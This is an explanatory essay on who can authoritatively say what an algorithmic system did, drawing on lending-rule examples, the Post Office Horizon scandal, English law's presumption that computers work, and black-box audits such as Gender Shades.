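# Who may say what an algorithm is doing: methods of interpretation and the authority behind them

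## Interpreting an algorithm: questions, evidence and authority

Interpreting an algorithm means explaining what it did and why, using evidence such as its code, its records or the experience of people who dealt with it. The object of study is usually an algorithmic system, which is software together with the data, people and procedures through which it produces results. A bank's credit system, for example, includes the scoring model, the past loans that shaped it, the clerk who types in an applicant's income and the policy that determines which scores lead to refusal. A reading is an account of what such a system did, how it came to do it, what it was for, or whether it was acceptable. Developers, auditors, regulators, courts and refused applicants often hold different readings of the same system, and they can still disagree when they all have the same evidence.

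### Two lending rules

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applications and refused 200 of them. All 200 refused applicants earned less than 20,000 a year and lived in the same postcode. None of the other 800 earned so little or lived there. Two rules could explain how the lender decides. The income rule declines anyone who earns less than 20,000 a year, and the postcode rule declines anyone who lives in that postcode.

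| Applicant | Number in the past records | Income rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns under 20,000, lives in the postcode | 200 | Decline | Decline |
| Earns 20,000 or more, lives elsewhere | 800 | Approve | Approve |
| Earns 20,000 or more, lives in the postcode | 0 | Approve | Decline |
| Earns under 20,000, lives elsewhere | 0 | Decline | Approve |

Nobody can use these records to tell the rules apart, and another thousand records of the same two kinds of applicant would not help. The rules give different results only for a kind of applicant not yet in the records, such as a resident of the postcode who earns 45,000.

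Philosophers call this underdetermination, when the evidence fits two or more incompatible readings equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday example. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, I know you did not buy six oranges, but I cannot tell whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Underdetermined evidence can still exclude many readings, as the lender's records exclude every rule that would have approved any of the 200. The same entry distinguishes transient underdetermination, which further evidence could resolve, from the permanent kind, which no possible evidence could. The lending case is transient as long as someone can inspect the code or submit a test application. If the lender has replaced the software and deleted the old version, the records may be the only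 evidence anyone will ever have.

Machine learning routinely produces such cases. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) illustrate one much like the lending rules, in which two models give the same prediction for every past example but differ in which variable matters. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film whose witnesses contradict one another. The paper's own subject is a worse situation, in which equally good models give different predictions for people already in the data. The researchers fitted models to records that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered on COMPAS, a score of defendants' risk of reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a conflicting prediction for over 17% of individuals, and the choice among such models could change the prediction for 44%.

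They also prove a limit on this kind of conflict. If the model in use is wrong about a share *R* of the records, and a competitor is wrong about at most *R* + *ε*, the two can disagree on at most 2*R* + *ε* of them. With only two possible answers, one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. Both lending rules reproduce the lender's past decisions without error, so the limit is zero. A check of those records would find no conflicting predictions, even if the rules treated the next applicant differently.

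Developers face this problem when they train a model. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a training process is underspecified if it could return many models with similar expected error. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) instead defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on unfamiliar kinds of cases, and this is the definition that applies to the two lending rules. A developer who trained a model on the 1,000 records could end up with something like either rule, and test cases set aside from the same records would not show the difference. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a similar problem, because more than one set of internal connections can account for a single behaviour.

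### Four questions about one system

Suppose an inspector now reads the lender's code and finds the postcode rule. This answers only one of at least four questions people ask about a system: what it did, what caused it to do that, what its makers or users meant it to do, and whether what it did was acceptable.

The records had already shown what the system did. The inspector learns from the code what caused the 200 refusals and can predict what will happen to the well-paid resident, but still doesn't know the rule's purpose. The lender may have picked the postcode because earlier loans there went unpaid, because a postcode is cheaper to check than a payslip, or because somebody didn't want to lend to the people who live there. The code would be the same in each case. A memo in which the head of lending asks for a rule to screen out low earners is good evidence of what she wanted, but it doesn't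 show whether the code checks income or whether a programmer in a hurry used postcodes as a shortcut.

Correct results can also hide a wrong cause. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, retells a story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to tell the weather apart. Someone who knew only that it classified the photographs correctly and that its builders meant it to recognise tanks would get the cause wrong.

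Zednik takes his division of questions from David Marr, who studied vision and asked what a system does, why, how, and where in its machinery. For Zednik, asking why means asking which regularity in the world the system's behaviour follows, for example whether a high risk score goes with low income or with a foreign birthplace. Whether that behaviour is acceptable is a separate question, because the answer depends on a standard as well as on the facts, and the standard can change without any change to the system. The two questions are easy to confuse because an examiner who finds that high scores go with a foreign birthplace has learned something about the cause and also nearly has grounds for a charge of discrimination.

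In the United States, the test for lending discrimination under Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the rule removes the "effects test" from the regulation and states that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, which is unintended harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice. A lender's postcode rule might, for example, turn away Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants, with no sign of intent to discriminate. Even if the lender's code and decisions were the same on 20 July and 22 July, the verdict under Regulation B could differ.

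That standard is itself in dispute. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports the lenders' complaint that the state's rule pushes them toward race-conscious choices. Neither lawsuit depends on what any particular lender's software did.

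### Interpretable to whom?

Which of the four questions matters depends a good deal on who is asking. The usual starting point for this idea is *Interpretable to Whom?*, a workshop paper by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018). It takes up several researchers' complaint that it is little use asking whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. The paper sorts the people around a machine learning system into six roles, which it illustrates with a loan example. Creators build or own the system. Operators are the customer-facing staff who enter the data and receive the results, and executors are the senior staff who set the policy for acting on those results. The decision-subject is the loan applicant, while data-subjects are earlier borrowers whose records trained the model. Examiners, such as financial regulators, audit or investigate the system.

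What counts as understanding an algorithm depends on a person's role. In Zednik's version of the example, a teller has to know to enter a date of birth with the year first, and a back-office employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. Neither fact helps an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, written by largely the same group as Tomsett's paper, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) traced the field's confusion over the word "interpretable" to communities that mean different things when they ask "Why?" of an AI. They thought these communities' concerns were broadly compatible. Tomsett and colleagues were less sure that this holds for individual roles, since an applicant wants to know what would lower her risk score, and the lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the score.

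Some papers still sort needs by group. *Transparent AI* (2025), for example, divides them among technical experts, business leaders, regulators and end users. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) criticises this approach and describes what people know separately from what they need. The separation makes sense for a refused applicant who is also a statistician, since she has expert knowledge but needs what other applicants need.

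One of the six roles, "examiner", is too broad for disputes over what a system did. Tomsett and colleagues use it for financial regulators, a defendant's lawyers and the jurors of a military tribunal, although these people differ in what they can demand to see and in whether anyone has to act on their conclusions. A list of seven interpreters preserves those differences. The last is the affected person, anyone whom a system makes a decision about or whose treatment it changes.

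| Interpreter | What they can usually see | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data, test results, design notes; often little of what happens after the sale | Whether the system works as designed, and what to change if it does not |
| Deploying organisation | Inputs, outputs and its own procedures; often not the inside of a model it bought | Whether to rely on this output in this case |
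| Auditor | Whatever a contract or a public interface opens up, from the full model to bare answers | Whether the system's behaviour meets a stated standard |
| Regulator | Complaints, and whatever the law lets it demand | Whether someone broke a rule, and what remedy to seek |
| Court | What the parties put before it | Enough to decide the dispute between them |
| Journalist or researcher | Public records, leaks, volunteers' data, tests from outside | Whether there is a pattern that others should know about |
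| Affected person | Their own data, the decision, perhaps a notice of reasons | Why it happened to them, and whether they can change it |

The lending example shows that the people who need evidence about an algorithm may not have enough of it. When the first well-paid resident of the postcode applies and is refused, her refusal is the only observation that distinguishes the two rules. But she can't rule out the many other possible explanations without the lender's records, which the lender has no particular reason to examine.

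The lender may even have a reason not to look. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that developers largely hold a monopoly on information about how their systems work, and that they can benefit legally from staying ignorant of the rest, since a company may be liable for failing to act on dangers it knew of. Developers also write most of the documentation, so they choose which features and consequences to include. Tomsett and colleagues accepted that a system's owners would ultimately decide how far to open it to each role.

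### What a method takes for granted

More access would help, but any amount of evidence still has to be interpreted. An epistemic commitment is something a method must assume for its results to count as knowledge. The plainest one concerns the step from past cases to new ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) restates the old problem that deductive logic does not require any relationship between observed and unobserved data. Every prediction therefore depends on some assumption about how the data are structured. Anyone who concludes from the 1,000 records that the lender turns away the poor has made such an assumption, probably without noticing, because income seems a more natural reason to refuse a loan than an address.

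Experiments also rely on assumptions. Suppose an auditor invents an applicant who lives in the postcode and earns 45,000, and the lender declines the application. The income rule predicted approval, but the result refutes it only if the lender accepted the stated income, no other rule blocked the application, and the software had not changed since the old records. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases that show how hard it is to know which assumption to drop. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they again kept the theory and postulated a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist.

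A commitment of this sort limited one of the closest outside examinations of a real credit model. Upstart, a US lending platform, uses machine learning on data that include borrowers' education. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups that the law firm Relman Colfax would act as independent monitor, with access to the model and its data. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes a search for close proxies, which are variables whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with something like race. One would want to know whether the postcode is such a variable. The monitor found no close proxies, but it tested the inputs one at a time, and a model of this kind can combine inputs into temporary variables that this method does not examine. The result therefore shows that the model has no close proxies only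 if any such proxy would have shown up in a single input. The monitor says explicitly that it could not rule out proxies formed by combining inputs.

### Being believed and being obeyed

Few people can repeat an examination like that one, so most have to decide whether to believe the monitor. Epistemic authority is a standing that gives others good reason to believe what someone says on a subject. Binding authority is the power to decide which account others must act on, whether or not they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives reasons for belief, as a doctor's diagnosis does, from practical authority, which gives reasons for action. Philosophers disagree about what entitles anyone to either, but in practice someone can clearly have one without the other.

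Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, had a good claim to be believed about what the model did but little power to change it. It found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate, and it identified an alternative that would probably have narrowed the gap and remained viable for the business. The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must be willing to give up. The monitor measured the uncertainty in the existing model's performance and proposed accepting any alternative that performed within that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, and said the monitor's approach would sacrifice too much accuracy. Upstart declined this recommendation, though it adopted nearly all the others, and the monitorship ended at an impasse. The monitor conceded that a court might take a different approach,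 so it had more authority on what the model did than on what the law required.

In a nearly opposite case, the Massachusetts attorney general settled in July 2025 with Earnest, a student loan company, over an underwriting model that included the average default rate at an applicant's college. Like a postcode, that rate describes a group the applicant belongs to. The state alleged, among other things, that the variable made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the variable, and drop a rule that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status.

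No court had found the allegations true. The settlement was an assurance of discontinuance. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 5* allows the attorney general to accept one from anyone "alleged" to have broken the law, instead of going to court. The attorney general's office had an investigator on the case and may well have been right about the variable. But Earnest's duty to stop using the variable comes from the assurance, and would be the same if the company, or everyone else, thought the state had misread the model.

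## The developer's account from code, documents and intentions

An investigator trying to learn what software does usually begins with the company that built it. Its developers wrote the code, kept the records and know what they intended, so there is good reason to believe them. For more than a decade, British courts accepted the developer's account of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, and convicted hundreds of people partly on that basis. The developer's own records eventually disproved that account.

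### From a specification to a statement

Suppose the lender gives the inspector who found the postcode rule full access to its code and records. She starts with the specification, the document that sets out what the software should do. The program is supposed to decline anyone who earns less than 20,000 a year. She then reads the source code, the instructions the programmers wrote, and finds no income check. The program compares the applicant's postcode with a list in a separate file, so she asks for that file too. The change records, which give the date and author of every edit, show that a programmer replaced the income check with the postcode check in March and left a note that payslips took too long to verify. Finally, she reads the error logs, where the software and its support staff record faults, and finds that on two days in June the list failed to load and the program declined everybody.

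The developer can now make the general claim that the program declines anyone whose postcode is on the list. She can also make claims about particular cases, for example that it declined an applicant on 4 May because of the applicant's postcode. These need more evidence, because the code doesn't show what the clerk typed that day, which version of the list was in use, or whether the program was working.

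Nobody can read a large system this closely from end to end. There is also a mathematical limit, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. No general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Reviewers can still prove things about particular programs, and could easily do so for the two lending rules. With a large system, they read the parts that look important, run tests and use their judgement.

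In 1998 engineers at ICL Pathway, the company building the Horizon system, reported on its accounting code in a document that the public inquiry later published. They criticised a routine for reversing the sign of a number. Given a negative number, it took the absolute value, and given a positive number *d*, it computed *d* − 2*d*. The engineers concluded that whoever wrote this "clearly has no understanding of elementary mathematics". But *d* − 2*d* equals −*d*, so the routine gives the right answer. The review gave good reason to expect faults elsewhere in Horizon, but this routine would not have caused errors in a branch's accounts.

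### What the reviewer takes for granted

The method rests on at least three assumptions. One is that the code under examination is the code that ran. Computers normally run a translated version of the source code, and the translation can add things. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described how to alter a compiler, the program that does the translating, so that it inserts a secret way into the login program and copies the alteration into every later compiler. The source code of both programs would show no sign of the changes. An inspector is more likely to encounter an ordinary mix-up, such as an old version left running in one office.

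*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a cryptographic remedy. Before making any decisions, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its rule without disclosing it. With each decision it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the committed rule, applied to the applicant's data, gives that answer, without learning anything else about the rule. This prevents the lender from secretly using a different rule for some applicants. The proof does not show that the data are correct, so it would still pass if a clerk had mistyped the applicant's income.

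The reviewer also assumes that the records are complete. A log contains only what someone set it up to record, and old records disappear. Before Horizon, some branches used a Post Office accounting program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for its users, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Campaigners and people who came forward had to piece together how it worked.

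The third commitment is that the makers produced what they intended. The lender's specification was wrong about its own program, and documents can also be deliberately misleading. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, examined the engine software behind the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The documentation gave an acoustic label to the function that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran, so a reviewer who relied on the label would have thought the function concerned noise.

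### Kroll's case against inscrutability

If the lender tells the inspector that its model is too complicated for anyone to explain, she can still ask what the model is for and what evidence persuaded the lender that it served that purpose. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist and lead author of *Accountable Algorithms*, rejects the lender's excuse in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) because the lender chose to build or buy the model, had a purpose in doing so, and decided that it was good enough to use. The inspector can examine any answers the lender gives. If it has none, she has learned, without looking inside the model, that it has been refusing people loans with a tool it had no grounds to trust. Kroll thinks that systems often look like black boxes because the people who control them have the power to withhold information.

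This is a good argument about purpose and about whether the lender behaved acceptably, but it does less to establish what caused a decision. A lender might truthfully reply that it chose the model because it predicted defaults better than the alternatives on past data. The inspector can check that reason, but it doesn't show whether the model turned down a particular applicant because of her income or her address. Kroll accepts that people can also study a system through its inputs, outputs and outcomes, which gives the inspector evidence beyond the developer's account.

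Learned models widen this gap. If the lender trains a model on its 1,000 records, its programmers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's errors are small, rather than writing a postcode rule themselves. That code would be the same whether the finished model relied on income or on postcode. The inspector could still learn from the training records that postcode was among the inputs, which would refute a developer who claimed otherwise. The records would also show that the data contained no well-paid residents of the postcode, so the lender's own tests could not have distinguished an income rule from a postcode rule.

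The developer therefore has less special knowledge of a learned rule than of one somebody at the company wrote by hand. They know the data, the training procedure and the test results, but have to investigate the rule itself much as a well-equipped outsider would. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* notes that, as a result, people cannot get redress for a failure nobody can diagnose, and officials who use a model may not notice when it performs badly. But *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many decision systems use simpler learned models, such as decision trees, whose rules people can read.

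### Behaviour outside the code

Even a readable program may be only part of the explanation. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among people who build music recommendation software. In *Knowing Algorithms* (2013), he described algorithmic systems as large networks with "hundreds of hands reaching into them", adjusting and replacing parts. On this view, "the developer's account" is a simplification, because each person involved knows part of the system and there may be no one who knows how all of it currently behaves.

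Geiger (2017), in *Beyond opening up the black box*, applied Seaver's approach to Wikipedia. The site is a helpful test because it has a strong culture of open source code, so secrecy is hardly an issue, and its bots are often simple. Geiger, a volunteer editor since 2004, tells a composite story about a professor who wanted to change some phrases in the article about them. The professor had to register an account, propose the change on the article's discussion page and add some short template text. A program called AnomieBot searches for that text and adds each request to a queue, which held 87 requests on 19 May 2015. A volunteer then reviews the request and decides.

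Anyone who reads AnomieBot's code can learn exactly how a request enters the queue, but not who works through the queue, how long that takes, or what those volunteers consider a reasonable request. These determine whether the article changes. Geiger adds that a newcomer may not know the organisation to three familiar obstacles to understanding a system: secrecy, not being able to read code, and the difficulty of interpreting machine learning. The evidence is one insider's experience of an unusual institution. A programmer could also fairly reply that AnomieBot does what its code specifies, although the professor wanted to know about the article.

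People inside an organisation can lack the same knowledge. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 practitioners who had worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, nearly all in social security. Developers had ended up advising on matters such as which facts about a person should count as signs of fraud, often without guidance from experts in the field. Policy-makers and end-users relied on developers to interpret a system's limitations. One interviewee said it was hard "to get a focused answer" about how people would use the model. Eleven interviews cannot show how common this is, but they point to a difficulty for Kroll. If the inspector asks such an agency why it chose its system, the managers may refer her to developers who had to guess what the managers wanted.

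### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches around 2000. ICL Pathway, which became part of Fujitsu, built and ran the system. Sub-postmasters, who were self-employed and worked under contract to the Post Office, ran most branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and if the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt.

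A shortfall between a branch's cash and Horizon's total could mean that cash had gone missing through theft or a mistake at the counter, or that Horizon had calculated the total wrongly. A sub-postmaster could not tell which from the screen. The procedures around the software favoured the first explanation. From 2005 the system required sub-postmasters to accept the figures at the end of each accounting period before they could continue trading. It had no button for disputing the figures, so anyone who wanted to object had to telephone a helpline. Seaver and Geiger would look for the cause of a sub-postmaster's debt in the Post Office's contract and procedures as well as in the code, since these turned the number Horizon produced into money owed.

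Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, disputed his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and he defended himself without a lawyer. In January 2007 the High Court found that Horizon had been "working properly in all material respects" and that the shortfall was real. He had to pay about £26,000 plus the Post Office's costs of roughly £321,000. Prosecutors also relied on Fujitsu's assurances about the system in criminal cases. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. In July 2025 the chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report. It put the number of people eligible for redress at about 10,000 and recorded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

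The developer's reading was discredited when other people saw the developer's records. Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued the Post Office as a group, and in December 2019 the High Court (2019) ruled on the Horizon Issues, a list of questions about how reliable the system was and who could alter its data. The claimants had obtained Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which support staff described faults and workarounds, and its much larger collection of incident records. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing the log. The two sides' expert witnesses agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. An appendix to the judgment, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years branches experienced them.

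One of them is named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington. In 2015 a sub-postmistress moved £8,000 from her main branch to a smaller one she also served. When she entered the delivery, the screen failed to clear, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. It recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, but the branch had received only £8,000 in notes, so the accounts showed a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over five years. The designers had plainly meant each delivery to count once. Anyone who assumed that Horizon worked as they intended would have concluded that the sub-postmistress was £24,000 short.

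Fujitsu staff had known of another fault for much longer. The Callendar Square bug, which appeared at a branch in Falkirk, could stop what a clerk entered at one counter from appearing on the terminal at another, so a clerk might enter a transfer twice. In February 2006, less than a year before the court ruled against Castleton, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". The entry doesn't show that the bug had affected Castleton's branch, but it is evidence that people could conclude little from a general assurance that Horizon worked.

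The evidence about remote access also damaged the Post Office's case. The Post Office had publicly denied that anybody could change a branch's accounts from elsewhere. If that were true, every entry under a sub-postmaster's name must have come from someone in the branch. Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, testified that he and his colleagues had inserted transactions into branch accounts from Fujitsu's offices. A Fujitsu witness first said that Roll was mistaken and later had to correct his own statement. The High Court accepted that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that in the early system these entries could look like the sub-postmaster's own. So even without proof that Fujitsu had altered a particular account, the records alone could no longer establish who had made an entry.

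The judge found that bugs had caused shortfalls many times and that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". He thought much better of the version in use by 2019. These findings were about the system in general. Later trials were to decide what had happened in each claimant's branch, but the parties settled first. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

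Horizon supports much of Kroll's argument. Programmers had written its rules by hand, and its support staff had described many of its faults in plain English. The system was opaque to the sub-postmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu kept the records to themselves. Williams concluded that people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The old excuse that all software has bugs may have made that easier. Helen Nissenbaum had warned in the 1990s that once people regard bugs as inevitable they stop worrying about them, an argument that *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* summarises. The Post Office could admit that every large system has some bugs and still insist that none had affected the branch in question.

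### The presumption that computers work

English law gives the developer's account some support. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer who wants the section restored, told the Lords that Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation (Hansard).

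The argument for the presumption is mainly that it saves the courts work. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister handling the matter in the Lords, listed the computer evidence that criminal courts see every day, including text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency. In her speech of 11 February 2026, in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), she warned that a broad duty to prove reliability could bring the courts to a standstill. Most of this evidence is accurate and undisputed, so a presumption lets courts concentrate on the cases where somebody has a reason for doubt. The old test didn't always achieve much. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills, because a witness who knew how a system normally behaved did not have to be a computer expert.

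A defendant may have reason to doubt computer evidence but no way to support that doubt. Computer Weekly complained that in the Horizon cases the burden of saying what was wrong fell on the party without access to the system. Levitt accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants, and suggested that convictions resting solely or mainly on computer evidence might need different treatment from routine messages. Chakrabarti's revised amendment tried to address the worry about cost. According to Hansard, it would let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, such as a text message both sides accept, but they would otherwise have to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, predicted in its response, *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), that practitioners would soon settle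 on what they had to produce and that the burden would ease with time.

It is less clear that a different rule would have saved the sub-postmasters. The New Law Journal reported that the ministry attributed their convictions to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* could point to no case in which anyone had cited the presumption against a sub-postmaster. A prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked might simply have called a Fujitsu engineer to testify that it did, much as the shop called its detective. To make a difference, the rule would probably also have had to require the prosecutor to produce the error logs.

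A learned model can run exactly as its programmers built it and still give a person the wrong score. With such systems in mind, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argued that the burden should move to the prosecution, which would have to prove that the computer was working properly. Even that proof would not show that the score was right.

The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025, but the presumption is still in place. On 10 March 2026 Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after the minister indicated that she preferred to act through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for more than a decade, was willing that month to give the minister the benefit of the doubt. But he told the House, as Hansard records, that using court rules "leaves in place the absurdity" of holding computer evidence to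 be reliable when everyone knows that it often isn't. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. They approved draft rules on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The committee's next set of amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, contained nothing on the subject.

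## Audits that query a system from outside

People who can't see a company's code or records can still test its system by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. This is called a black-box audit. The auditor submits an input, changes one of its attributes, submits it again, and compares the two outputs.

Querying a system can settle questions that past records cannot. To tell the income rule from the postcode rule, an auditor could submit two applications for the same well-paid applicant, one with an address in the postcode and one with an address elsewhere. Only the postcode rule would treat the two applications differently.

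### Choosing the inputs

Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, distinguish two kinds of audit. One, the "Bobby" audit, checks a precise rule, as a police officer on the beat checks for illegal parking. Suppose a flight search site states that it sorts flights by price. A single search that puts a more expensive flight above a cheaper one disproves the statement. Proving it would require trying every possible search, which is rarely feasible. After 1,000 random searches without a violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 searches in 1,000 break the rule.

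In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor has no stated rule to check, so they collect many of the system's results, use them to build a surrogate (a model that imitates the system), and study the surrogate. An auditor might use this method to check whether a flight site favours an airline it does business with. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, once showed a similar bias by putting competitors' flights on the second page. But a surrogate can match every result the auditor collected and still be wrong about other inputs.

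*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 audits and catalogues their methods. Some researchers query a system through the interface a company offers to programmers. Others write scripts that pose as users, known as sock puppets, or recruit ordinary users to run the tests. Scripts give the auditor the most control, because the auditor can create two accounts with the same age, location and history that differ only in sex. Testing with matched profiles predates software, and Le Merrer and colleagues compare it to the tests that associations run at the doors of nightclubs.

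Volunteers can also donate records of what a platform showed them. These records come from real use, which scripted accounts only imitate. But two volunteers almost never differ in just one respect, and people who volunteer may not be typical users.

### What a gap of six points shows

Suppose a lender's website gives applicants a provisional yes or no. An auditor writes 500 profiles and submits each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The lender says yes to 150 of the men (30%) and 120 of the women (24%), a gap of 6 percentage points. Some of this may be chance, because another 500 profiles would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one such audit to the next:

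√(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 500) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

The formula treats the men and women as two separate samples. Because each profile appears in both groups, the auditor can get a more precise estimate by counting the pairs in which the lender's decisions differed. If the lender approved only the man in 40 pairs and only the woman in 10, the interval narrows to about 3.3 to 8.7 points.

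A smaller audit might have been inconclusive. With 250 profiles in each group and the same approval rates, the first formula gives an interval from −1.8 to 13.8 points, which includes zero, so the lender could say that nobody had shown any discrimination. A regulator who expected the lender to prove its fairness could reply that the same figures don't rule out a gap of 13 points. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes a parallel between auditing and statistical hypothesis testing, where the result also depends on who has the burden of proof and which errors people are willing to risk.

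The larger audit is good evidence that the lender approved men more often for these profiles. Since the auditor changed only the names, something about the names probably caused the difference. But the women's names might also have suggested a different age or ethnic background. The audit doesn't show whether a model used the name or a clerk read it, or whether anybody at the lender wanted this result. It is also weak evidence about other inputs. If all 500 profiles described people with salaried jobs, the gap among self-employed applicants could be larger, or could favour women.

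The interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the system stayed the same throughout the test. If the auditor submitted the men's applications on Monday and the women's on Friday, an update on Wednesday could have caused the whole gap. Submitting the applications in random order over a short period reduces this risk. Repeated queries can also distort the results, for instance if the lender's fraud check detects the same job and address under two names and blocks the second application.

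### Gender Shades and the meaning of normal use

An auditor also has to assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the system receives in normal use. Amazon and the researchers who ran one of the best-known black-box audits disagreed mainly about this assumption.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Megvii calls its product Face++. Because some widely used collections of face photographs were more than three-quarters male or more than 90% light-skinned, the researchers assembled their own from photographs of members of parliament in six countries. Of these members, 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. The researchers grouped the faces by skin type using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

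The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin type, MIT News reported error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% in two of the programs, only slightly better than random guessing.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
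|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions and greatly reduced their errors. The researchers had not yet shared their collection with any company, so the companies probably did not improve just by training on the test photographs.

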